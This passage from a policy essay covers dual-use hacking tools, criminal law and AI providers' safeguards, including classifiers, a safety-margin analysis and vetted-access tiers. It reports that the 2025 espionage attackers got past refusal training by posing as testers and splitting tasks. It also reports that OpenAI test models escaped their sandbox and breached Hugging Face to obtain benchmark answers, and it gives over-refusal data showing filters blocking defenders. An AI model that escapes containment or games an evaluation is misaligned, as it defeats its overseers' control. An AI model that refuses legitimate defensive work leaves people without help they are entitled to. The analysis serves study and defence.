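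For hacking, the narrower claim is partly right. The control list covers technology for developing intrusion software, so a detailed, unpublished lesson on making an exploit reliable against current protections could qualify without stretching the definition. But the claim fails for the exploit itself, which is what most attackers want, because BIS has left exploits off the list. Ordinary programming advice should also fall outside the controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the statute refers to information "necessary" for a listed item, while the regulations use "required" and limit that term to information peculiarly responsible for the controlled function.

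If some answers are controlled, the provider is probably the exporter, since it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Just Security warns that civil liability for export violations is strict, so a provider might be liable even when a user tricked the model into answering. It adds that a provider could not check each answer, because an expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate.

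ACE makes this easier for hacking than for missile design, because most private users in most countries could receive even a controlled explanation without a licence. The provider would still have to identify users in embargoed countries, people working for certain governments, and many private users in China and Russia. It would also have to notice signs that a customer lacked permission to attack a system. A security firm can check a contract that names the client and the machines the firm may test, but a model provider often has only the conversation.

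## Criminal laws on hacking tools

A criminal court can often establish an intention that a model provider could only guess at. The provider has to decide at once whether to answer a request for an exploit, but by the time a court decides, the police may have seized the suspect's computer, read his messages and traced his victims.

Besides punishing break-ins, many countries punish people who make, sell or obtain hacking tools, even if nobody has used them yet. These laws are more relevant to use-agnostic code, because a court may have to judge a program and its owner before there is any victim.

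### The Budapest Convention

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which many European states, the US, Canada and Japan signed in 2001, commits its members to punish unauthorised access to computers, interception of data, damage to data and serious disruption of systems. Article 6 also covers anyone who produces, sells, procures, imports, distributes or possesses a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those offences, if they intend it to be used that way.

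The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* explains why the drafters chose the word "primarily". They considered covering only programs designed exclusively for crime, but prosecutors would rarely have been able to prove that. They also rejected covering every program and relying entirely on the intent of the accused. Under the compromise, a court looks first at the program's design, and the drafters expected this alone to exclude most dual-use tools.

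The prosecution must then prove that the accused, whether they made the program, sold it or kept a copy, directly intended somebody to use it for an offence. Article 6 also expressly excludes tools for authorised testing or for protecting a computer. A security firm therefore has two defences, one based on the tool and the other on its client's permission.

Members can opt out of most of Article 6, and each writes its own version into national law. The British and German versions treat dual-use tools very differently.

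### Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act

Parliament added section 3A to the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* in 2006. It contains three offences, each with a maximum sentence of two years:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering an "article", intending that somebody use it in a computer offence
- supplying or offering an article, believing that somebody is likely to use it that way
- obtaining an article in order to commit such an offence, or to supply it for one

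None of the three offences depends on what the article was designed for. According to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, an article can be any program or data in electronic form. Even an ordinary network scanner counts if the person downloading it plans to attack somebody with it.

The second offence worries researchers most, because the supplier need not want an attack. Prosecutors must prove the supplier believed the article was likely to be used in an offence, and suspicion is not enough. The Act does not define "likely", so prosecutors look at what the article does and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sending a tool to a closed, vetted list of security professionals is easier to defend than posting it openly. Prosecutors also ask whether the developer made the tool solely for crime, whether legitimate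 sellers offer it widely, whether many people use it lawfully, and how its use in the offence compares with its original purpose.

Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, objected to an early version of these questions because much software is free, the Computer Crime Research Center reported. His objection applies to the volunteer maintainer from the first section, whose tests are free, have few users and sit on a public website. The maintainer may well believe that some attacker will try the tests on copies that nobody has updated. The tests' good purpose helps on some of the questions, but the offence depends on what the maintainer believes. Prosecutors would probably decide that a charge would not serve the public interest, but the maintainer cannot rely on that in advance.

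There is little evidence on prosecutions. Lewys Martin, who attacked the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, pleaded guilty to a section 3A offence and three other kinds of computer offence. The Court of Appeal upheld his two-year sentence in 2013. Mudd, a teenager, wrote a program for flooding websites with traffic and sold it to customers. He and his customers carried out 1.7 million attacks. Section 3A was meant to stop this trade, but the offences he admitted under the Act were the older ones of unauthorised access and impairing computers. These two cases suggest that the tool offence matters less once there are victims, since the older offences can carry longer sentences.

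Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) described concern among malware researchers that section 3A could affect many of their tools. In evidence to the UK Parliament in 2026, supporters of reform cited their 2023 survey, in which 71 per cent of threat-intelligence researchers feared breaching the Act by accident. The survey covered the entire Act, however, so it does not show how much of the fear comes from section 3A. In their evidence, the supporters complained mainly about the Act's ban on all unauthorised access.

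### Section 202c of the German Criminal Code

Germany's Section 202c, in force since August 2007, focuses on the program. It punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. A speaker at a 2009 conference of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, pointed out the oddity that German law punished preparing to spy on data but not a failed attempt to do so.

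Three people brought constitutional complaints. One managed a firm that did penetration tests. Another was a Berlin professor who gave students tools such as nmap, a widely used network scanner, and knew that a few had misused them. The third was a Linux user who feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

*2 BvR 2233/07* (2009), a decision of Germany's Constitutional Court, rejected all three complaints because the law did not cover what the complainants did. The court distinguished a program's purpose from its suitability. Even a program that is especially suitable for hacking falls outside section 202c unless its developer wrote or modified it intending to commit these offences. That intention must also show outwardly, for example in the program's form or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. Under this test, section 202c did not cover Nmap.

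The penetration testers were a harder case because they also used malware from anonymous hacker forums. The court accepted that criminals had probably written these programs for crime. But the testers worked with the consent of the computers' owners, so they were not preparing an offence. They could lawfully obtain the malware even if the forums' other visitors were probably criminals.

On the view the court applied, the accused has the required intent if they expect somebody to use the program for a crime and accept this, even if they don't want the crime to happen. The Convention's drafters had asked for direct intent. The professor, who knew about his students, might have been in trouble under the court's standard if his tools had been malware.

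The Chaos Computer Club and the German computer-science society had both told the court that a program has no definite purpose, because its purpose depends on the situation in which somebody uses it. The court responded by relying on the developer's purpose, much as the EU AI Act relies on the provider's. But a developer would find it harder than a provider to avoid the rules with a disclaimer, because judges can examine the program as well as the paperwork.

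The British and German laws lead to different results in some common cases:

| Case | UK section 3A | German section 202c |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody downloads an ordinary scanner to attack a stranger | Offence | No offence at this stage |
| A tester obtains criminal malware for an authorised test | No offence | No offence |
| A maintainer posts tests for a flaw that many copies still have | Offence if the maintainer believes criminal use is likely | No offence |
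| A seller advertises a password stealer to thieves | Offence | Offence |

The British law can cover an attacker who uses ordinary tools, but it also puts more honest people at risk of prosecution. The German law protects honest people better, but it allows an attacker to collect dual-use tools.

Even after the 2009 decision, a draft amendment for a commission of the Bundestag (2013), the German parliament, referred to continuing uncertainty in security firms and universities. It recommended a study of how the computer-crime laws affected the search for flaws. All three complainants had challenged the law in advance, so their complaints are evidence that people feared prosecution, but not that anyone was prosecuted.

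### The British plan for a researchers' defence

In December 2025 the UK's security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers, and in May 2026 the government announced that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act. People briefed on the plan told The Record, for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, that it would protect only scanning of internet-facing systems and that researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw. They could not then check that the flaw was real, although system owners usually want proof before they act.

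The defence would also be limited to British nationals with accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, which about 300 people have, or 0.4 per cent of the workforce. They would have to do the tests themselves rather than direct others, and the plan does not address AI agents. Officials reportedly fear that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. The Home Office was still refining the proposal in May. As described, it would not apply to section 3A, and the volunteer maintainer would be very unlikely to qualify.

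### When a model writes the tool

These laws assume that a person wrote the tool for some purpose. If a model wrote it, the person with the clearest intention is the user. Under section 3A, a user who requests an exploit in order to attack a hospital commits an offence on obtaining it, whatever the code looks like. The chat log may help prove the user's intention, but a careful attacker will have told the model that the attack was an authorised test. The police would then need other evidence, such as a list of targets or messages to accomplices.

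German law is harder to apply because it depends on the developer's intention. The most plausible developer is the user who described the program, since the model is not a person. The Federal Constitutional Court required an outward sign of that intention. A chat log might count, but the court mentioned only the program's form and marketing, and left the details to the ordinary courts. If the code looks like any other scanner, the user may not have broken section 202c.

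Providers of general coding models are unlikely to be liable under the Convention's test, since nobody designed their models primarily for crime. A company that advertised a model for stealing passwords would be at greater risk. General providers' liability under section 3A is less certain. A large provider knows that some of its customers are criminals, but that knowledge probably doesn't amount to a belief that any particular script is likely to be used in an attack. The case against the provider would be stronger if its own staff had linked an account to a ransomware gang and left it open.

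This gives providers a bad incentive, because a company that reviews suspicious conversations forms beliefs that a less careful competitor does not. US export rules deal with this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A provider that reviews such conversations and then closes the account should be safe under either approach.

Some American states are considering duties for developers that do not depend on intent. Michigan's HB 4668 would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model". *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the security-policy group Disclose.io, found that ten such state bills regulate developers rather than researchers, and that none contains a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. A cautious developer could comply by refusing requests from honest security testers, who would have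 no legal argument against the refusal.

Agents acting on their own create a gap in the criminal law. Suppose the water company's IT staff tell an agent to test the company's network, and it follows a connection into a supplier's server and exploits a flaw there. The basic British offence of unauthorised access requires the accused to know that the access is unauthorised, and the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors that recklessness is not enough. The more serious offence of impairing a computer covers recklessness about the damage, but the accused must still know that the act is unauthorised. If the staff did not know this, probably nobody has committed either offence, though the staff may have if they read the agent's log and let it continue.

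### The US enforcement order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. The lawyers Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026) report that it directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing criminal statutes against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer without authorisation, or who uses AI agents to access data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. The rest of the order deals mainly with government defences and a voluntary framework for developers, including benchmarks of what their models can do.

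The enforcement clause creates no new offence and needs no definition of a hacking tool. It depends on whether access was authorised, which the AI Act and the encryption controls left out. The computer's owner knows whether it was, and an attacker cannot easily fake the owner's consent once investigators ask. The clause should place little burden on lawful users as long as prosecutors respect the distinction between research and attack.

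Since 2022 a Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. But the CyberUp Campaign's *CyberUp view on the DoJ's new guidance for prosecutors* points out that the policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing. The campaign wants a defence in British law partly for this reason. The order does not settle the case of the runaway agent either, because it targets people who use agents for crime.

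### Finding the attacker, and the damage before trial

Identifying an attacker can be difficult even with a provider's records, because the account may be in a stolen name. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the provider has no records.

The attacker may also be abroad. A foreigner who attacks a British computer can be guilty under British law, because British courts can hear a case with a "significant link" to the country, such as a target there. But it may be hard to bring him to Britain for trial. Tool offences are also hard to enforce against people abroad. The Chaos Computer Club told the German court that section 202c did not significantly restrict criminals' access to malware, because they could get it from foreign sources.

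A successful case can take a long time. Investigators spent nearly two years on the 2024 attack on Transport for London, with help from the FBI, Europol and the Australian police. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack caused an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income, and disrupted the lives of at least seven million people. In July 2026 a London court sentenced Owen Flowers, 19, and Thalha Jubair, 20, to five and a half years each. Police arrested Flowers when he was 17, and he breached his bail twice during the investigation.

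The British government wants to shorten the dangerous period with Cybercrime Risk Orders, due in late 2027 or early 2028. These would let the authorities restrict what a suspect does before there is enough evidence to prosecute, and breaching one could lead to prison. Paul Foster, who heads the National Crime Agency's cybercrime unit, said they would have let the police arrest Flowers sooner. Adam Pilton, a security consultant, doubts that they will work, because the people subject to them will be skilled enough to hide their activity from most officers. The orders would also restrict people who have not been convicted, so the evidence for suspecting them would need to be good.

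## How AI providers try to judge the purpose of a request

AI providers that try to judge a request's purpose use intent inference, which means guessing the purpose from the request, its context and the person's past behaviour. Because these guesses are unreliable, providers base most of their safeguards on what the person asks for and treat that as a sign of their purpose.

### Training, filtering and review

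Developers start by training the model itself to refuse. According to Linder and colleagues, they usually write a detailed policy and then train the model on examples derived from it, some produced by people and some by other AI systems. A trained model responds to the whole conversation, including any reason the user gives. This lets honest users explain their purpose, but it also lets dishonest users try to sway the model with a false one.

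Providers add safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and block those they rate as dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Claude Fable 5, which the company released to the public in June 2026. When a classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and the request goes to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

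Providers also review past use. They can infer little about purpose from one request to scan a server, but much more when one account sends thousands of requests aimed at many unrelated companies. As in a police investigation, the attack may be over by the time the pattern is clear.

### Four categories of security request

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use for cybersecurity.

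| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems, hiding an intrusion from security software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
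| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow, so any block is probably an error |

The prohibited category depends on the content of a request. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the listed techniques, such as evading detection. It blocks these techniques anyway because they can cause great harm and often appear in real attacks.

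Purpose matters most in the high-risk category. According to Anthropic, a legitimate test differs from an attack in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Those are the right questions, and criminal courts ask them too. But a classifier cannot check the answers, so Fable 5 is meant to refuse both legitimate testers and criminals until Anthropic can better limit access to people it trusts.

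Anthropic's approach to vulnerability finding depends on what other models can do, not only on the content or purpose of a request. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to find a flaw if many other models could find it too, since an attacker would gain little, and to refuse if only Fable 5 could. The set of flaws Fable 5 may find therefore grows as competitors improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around the safeguards applies similar reasoning to Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that found it just before then would have helped an attacker greatly, but finding it today would help little because every scanner detects it.

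A rule like this is hard for users to predict, because nobody knows how difficult an undiscovered flaw is to find. The volunteer maintainer's request for the flaws in a library could fall into three categories at once, since fixing a known flaw is benign, finding an ordinary one is low-risk, and finding a very obscure one is high-risk. The tests that make the old version fail could also be blocked, because they are technically exploits and Anthropic blocks the automatic generation of exploits. The water company's IT staff would be less likely to be blocked, but they still could be. General network administration is benign, but scanning systems that are open to the internet is low-risk dual use, which the classifiers often block.

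### The safety margin

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, so a provider has to choose which mistake it prefers. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and a security request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The company made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models and accepted that this would frustrate users.

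A wide margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches tasks that were probably harmless anyway, and still cannot get the model to build a chain of exploits. Anthropic put every Fable 5 jailbreak that it knew of at the end of June in this minor group, including the one reported by Amazon researchers that led to the US government's order against the model. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

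Fable 5's safeguards interfered with independent tests of the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 scored 93 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 56 per cent when the testers counted refusals as failures. Since the questions were about science, the biology filters probably caused more of the drop than the hacking filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company later moved the boundary of the biology classifier so that far fewer harmless requests trigger it.

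The company can therefore adjust the margin whenever it likes, which is useful when a filter is too strict. Users whose work depends on the model have no say in the margin and may not learn of a change until a request fails.

### An attack presented as a security test

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful break-ins. The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

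To get past Claude's refusal training, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive tests. They also split the operation into small technical tasks, each of which looked routine on its own. Most of their tools were ordinary open-source penetration-testing programs, so their commands also resembled a real tester's.

Anthropic detected the operation from its pattern of use. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, and some of the work continued for days. Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent, banned the accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. The users' behaviour was much better evidence of their purpose than what they said, but the pattern became clear only after some of the break-ins. This is also Anthropic's own account of an operation it caught, so it gives little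 idea of how many slower or smaller ones the company missed.

### Ignoring the stated reason

If anyone can invent a reason, a provider could simply stop listening to reasons. Linder and colleagues proposed this in February 2026. Their security experts wrote a collection of harmless, ambiguous and malicious requests and rated them only on their technical substance. Whenever two requests got the same ratings but seemed to deserve different answers, the team revised the rating system. It settled on five dimensions:

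- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would require
- how much the answer could improve somebody's security
- how often legitimate users make such a request

A provider turns these ratings into a policy by choosing cut-offs. The strictest of the team's three example policies allows answers only to requests with low risk and at least a moderate benefit for defenders. Suppose experts decided that the maintainer's request would contribute meaningfully to a medium-risk attack, but was also common, valuable to defenders and fairly demanding. The provider would refuse it under the strictest policy but answer it under the other two.

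The ratings separate some requests that older classifications treat as identical. Linder and colleagues compare two requests for help making a program start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on Cisco network equipment. Catalogues of hacking techniques put both in the same class, since intruders use this method to keep their access, but the experts saw a clear difference. Windows administrators set this up fairly often, it takes little skill, and antivirus software would probably notice any abuse. The Cisco request is rarer, takes expert skill, and concerns devices on which a hidden program is harder to detect.

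Under such a policy, neither attackers nor honest testers gain anything by saying they are testers, which is a real loss for honest testers who have a signed contract. Purpose still counts a little, because the team treats an unusual request as a weak sign of bad intent. The team adds that rarity alone proves nothing, since plenty of legitimate administrative work happens only once a year.

The main weakness is that the system rates each request by itself. An attacker can divide a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces, as the spies did in 2025, and each piece will get a low score. Linder and colleagues discuss that campaign and conclude that a provider must also look at requests together. The provider then has to review past use again, which causes delays, and an attacker can make the review harder by spreading the work over several accounts.

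Rating requests by content also requires raters who agree with each other. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much skill a task required, and they relied on their own careers to judge how common a request was. Providers could measure how common requests are from their own traffic, as Linder and colleagues recommend.

### Defenders who looked like attackers

A request can also look malicious because the person making it is dealing with an attack. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its staff needed to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models over the internet, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands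 and pieces of exploit code.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The model helped them reconstruct the timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys in hours instead of the usual days. Running it locally also kept the attacker's data and the credentials inside the company. Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. This is sensible for a firm with its own powerful computers, but a small business or volunteer project might not have the hardware to run the model.

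Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that refused most of the work. Anthropic's list of benign uses, published the same month, includes log analysis, incident response and the study of malware, so these refusals were errors by the company's own standard. They are easy to explain, because the log of an attack contains the same commands that a filter reading the text is meant to stop.

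The intruder was a group of models that OpenAI had been testing (OpenAI, 2026). Forlini explains that they had escaped from a restricted test environment and were looking for the answers to a hacking benchmark. No customer had asked for an attack, so a filter checking customers' requests for bad intentions would have found nothing. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* adds that OpenAI afterwards brought Hugging Face into its access programme for trusted defenders.

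Hugging Face said that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. The episode does show that content-based filters can fail defenders when delay does the most harm and there is no time to appeal.

### How often the safeguards get it wrong

The lockout was a single case. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, tested ten models on 430 tasks in November. Each task used vulnerable software, either real programs with publicly known flaws or challenges from hacking contests, and had three phases:

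1. In the analysis phase, the model had to find and explain a flaw in the code.
2. In the proof-of-concept phase, it received a description of the flaw and had to demonstrate that the flaw was real.
3. In the exploit phase, it had to use the flaw for an attacker's goal, such as running commands on the target or reading secret data.

The researchers treated every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. They rated proofs of concept with a weaponization score, which is higher when the finished code leaves an attacker less work to do. Level 1 code only triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program. Level 2 code gives an attacker limited control, and level 3 code is a powerful tool that still needs more engineering. Level 4 code already does the damage, or would after a trivial change such as replacing one command with another. The main results count levels 1 and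 2 as safe.

Nearly half of the proofs of concept, 193 of 430, were at level 4. Some flaws can't be demonstrated mildly. If a flaw lets strangers run commands on a server, for example, the obvious way to prove it is to run one.

To test whether the score was meaningful, the researchers gave two open-weight models a working proof of concept and asked them to turn it into an exploit. On level 4 tasks, DeepSeek's model succeeded 26 times out of 27 with the proof of concept and 15 times without it. MiMo also succeeded 26 times with it, up from 21 without. The numbers are small, but they support the idea that some proofs of concept provide most of an attack.

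Three security experts set the scores, and they often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.615, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below 0.667. Any two experts gave the same score about half the time, and in almost one case in five they disagreed about whether the request was safe or risky. The researchers settled these differences by majority vote. A safety classifier has to make a similar judgement in seconds, and there is often no agreed right answer for it to learn.

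The seven closed models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and did not include Fable 5. Five of them refused every risky request, but also between 28 and 62 per cent of the safe ones. Each of the five refused all 157 proofs of concept that the experts considered safe. Claude Opus 5.5, the most restrictive, also refused nearly half of the requests to find and explain a flaw, which is ordinary work for a maintainer.

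The researchers score each model by adding the share of safe requests it answers to the share of risky ones it refuses, then subtracting one. A crude rule that answers every analysis request and refuses everything else would score 0.733. The best closed model on this measure, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.724. It behaved almost exactly like the crude rule, so its safeguards apparently sorted requests by type without judging risk more finely. The two closed models that answered some risky requests were no better at judging them. Opus 4.8 refused 93 per cent of the lower-risk proofs of concept but only 76 per cent of the higher-risk ones.

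Provider filters, including those that hand the request to another model, caused 99.5 per cent of the closed models' refusals, rather than the models themselves. Some filters acted late. Opus 4.8 had worked through an average of almost 250,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before its provider stopped it. In 12 cases across two models, the provider blocked the request after the model had left a working proof of concept or exploit in its folder.

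Saebo and colleagues also tested whether explaining who is asking changes how models respond. To 50 of the tasks they added a short introduction in which the user claimed to be, for example, a student, a member of the software's own security team or a penetration tester with written permission. Three of the five models hardly changed their responses. Opus 5.5 answered fewer safe requests, between 37 and 51 per cent instead of 53 per cent. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky ones, between 21 and 51 per cent instead of 55 per cent. A legitimate user who gives an honest explanation could therefore get less help from Opus 5.5, and an attacker who gives a false one could get more from GPT-5.6 Terra.

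Of the 1,290 requests given to each of the three open-weight models, DeepSeek's model refused five, MiMo ten and GLM 5.3 none. The models completed 59 to 64 per cent of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check. Attackers refused by the closed models can use open-weight models instead, and so can defenders, as Hugging Face found.

*CyberDualEval* ran each model only once on each request, which limits its results. The flaws were also already known, so some of the "risky" answers would have told an attacker little that was new. The test counts every exploit as risky, though an authorised penetration tester may need one. It therefore measures how well safeguards judge content, and even a perfect score would not mean that a model could recognise an honest user.

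### Why most blocked requests are harmless

If malicious requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Providers do not know how many of their users are malicious, but suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a filter blocks 99 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would block about 100 harmless requests for every malicious one.

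Out of a million requests, 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless. The filter blocks 99 of the malicious requests and 9,999 of the harmless ones, so about 99 per cent of the 10,098 blocked requests are harmless. The table shows how this share changes with the rate of wrong blocks, if the filter still catches 99 out of 100 malicious requests.

| Harmless requests wrongly blocked | Number per million requests | Harmless share of all blocked requests |
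|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 49,995 | 99.8 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9,999 | 99.0 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 91.0 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | 100 | 50.2 per cent |

For even half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could block no more than about one in 10,000 harmless requests. *CyberDualEval* reports refusal rates thousands of times higher, but it measures them on security tasks, while much of a provider's traffic consists of requests for things like recipes and spreadsheets.

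The result also depends on who is asking, and the malicious share is surely higher among people who ask for help with exploits than among all users. If it were one in 100, the same filter would block 9,900 malicious and 9,900 harmless requests per million, so half its blocks would be correct. But thousands of people doing legitimate security work would lose access, and turning them away would hurt defenders most.

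A wider safety margin worsens the trade-off between blocking malicious requests and allowing harmless ones. Suppose that 100 in every million requests are malicious, and that widening the margin raises the share of malicious requests blocked from 95 to 99 per cent and the share of harmless ones blocked from 1 to 5 per cent. For every million requests, the filter then stops four more malicious ones and 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 harmless requests for each extra malicious one.

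Such a filter can still do more good than harm. A wrongly blocked user of Fable 5 usually gets an answer from a weaker model, while a single successful attack on a hospital can put lives at risk. In the first example, the filter stops about 101 harmless requests for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile if stopping the malicious request prevents more than 101 times the harm that one wrong block causes. It is hard to estimate how much harm a block prevents, because the attacker may send the same request to an open-weight model.

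Attackers can also try again. If a filter had an independent 99 per cent chance of catching each attempt, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that catches a request once will probably catch a close copy. Staff who review past use can treat 100 blocked requests from one account as good evidence, but their review is much less useful if the attacker opens a new account for every few attempts.

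These calculations suggest treating a block as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that the user is dangerous. If a provider reported every blocked user to the police, almost all the reports would be about innocent people. A provider that kept blocked requests for review and acted only on repeated or plainly criminal ones would accuse far fewer innocent people.

### Waiting for better filters

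On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier (most capable) models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

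Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

The arithmetic above helps explain why Anthropic held back releases. If a filter misses one malicious request in 100, the harm depends on what the model can do with that request. An error rate that is tolerable for a model that finds ordinary flaws may be unacceptable for one that can find and exploit flaws nobody else has found. Anthropic could widen the safety margin again, but it would then refuse even more maintainers and incident responders. A more accurate classifier would let it miss fewer malicious requests while also refusing fewer legitimate ones,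 which may be why it chose to wait.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. That is true of a model that stays on its developer's computers, but less true of the open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested.

The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough. Until then, defenders and other users go without the new models. Most attackers do too, which gives defenders more time to repair flaws with their existing tools.

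## Giving stronger tools to vetted users

Vetted access is an end-user-based control that gives fuller capabilities only to users whose identity and work the provider has checked. A provider can find out who is asking for an exploit even when it cannot tell why they want it.

A provider may give vetted users the same model as everyone else and change only the safeguards. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, but its classifiers block most security work. Only users Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, which refuses much less.

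### The argument for favouring defenders

Policy researchers set out the reasoning for such schemes in 2025 under the name "differential access". They observed that developers usually decide whether to release a hacking capability by looking at its harmful uses, and seldom ask whether defenders could use it safely. Refusing everybody does not keep the capability from attackers for long, because attackers can use open-weight models slightly behind the best ones, steal the best ones or, if they work for a large state, build their own. Meanwhile, defenders who obey the restrictions fall behind. The researchers therefore argued that developers should arrange access so that defenders benefit first.

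The proposal has three levels:

- **Promote access**, for low-risk capabilities. The developer releases the model openly and may pay or help important defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access**, for medium risks. The developer checks who users are, limits what each of them can do and monitors them.
- **Deny by default**, for the highest risks. Only a few defenders get access, or in the extreme case only the developer and governments.

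The level can also vary by defender, depending on how safely an organisation can handle the tool and how many others rely on that organisation. A maker of widely used software would get a powerful model early, while a small business might never get it. Under the proposal, a trusted operator, such as a government, could partly make up for this by keeping the model and using it to test other organisations' systems.

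The argument depends on defenders using their head start to repair flaws, because a flaw they find but do not repair will still be open when attackers get similar tools.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too good at hacking for general release. It chose the members itself, about 50 at first, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that about 150 more organisations would join if they met the company's security requirements. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications among the new organisations' sectors.

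Partners could use the model only for security work. According to *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of the model's safety documentation, classifiers monitored for misuse but did not block partners' requests. This makes sense for a small, vetted group, because almost every blocked request would come from a defender, and Anthropic's staff can follow up on an alert with a customer they know.

Mythos 5 replaced the preview in June. A US government order soon interrupted access. Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations once the government approved.

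In August, Anthropic began offering customers Claude Mythos 5's results without direct access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour happens when users can steer a model directly. Instead, a security product runs Mythos in the background and returns only outputs such as a patch or an alert, so the customer cannot ask it for an exploit. Similarly, the payment-only encryption software of 1998 was safer to export because its design restricted its use.

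The restriction works less well when the product returns a list of flaws. Claude Security, Anthropic's own scanner, does this for code the customer owns. An attacker would want the same kind of list for somebody else's code, so Anthropic still has to know whose code it is scanning.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On 6 October Anthropic opened Mythos to more users through its Cyber Verification Program, which had covered only less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, and existing Glasswing members move into the highest.

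| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it unlocks | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
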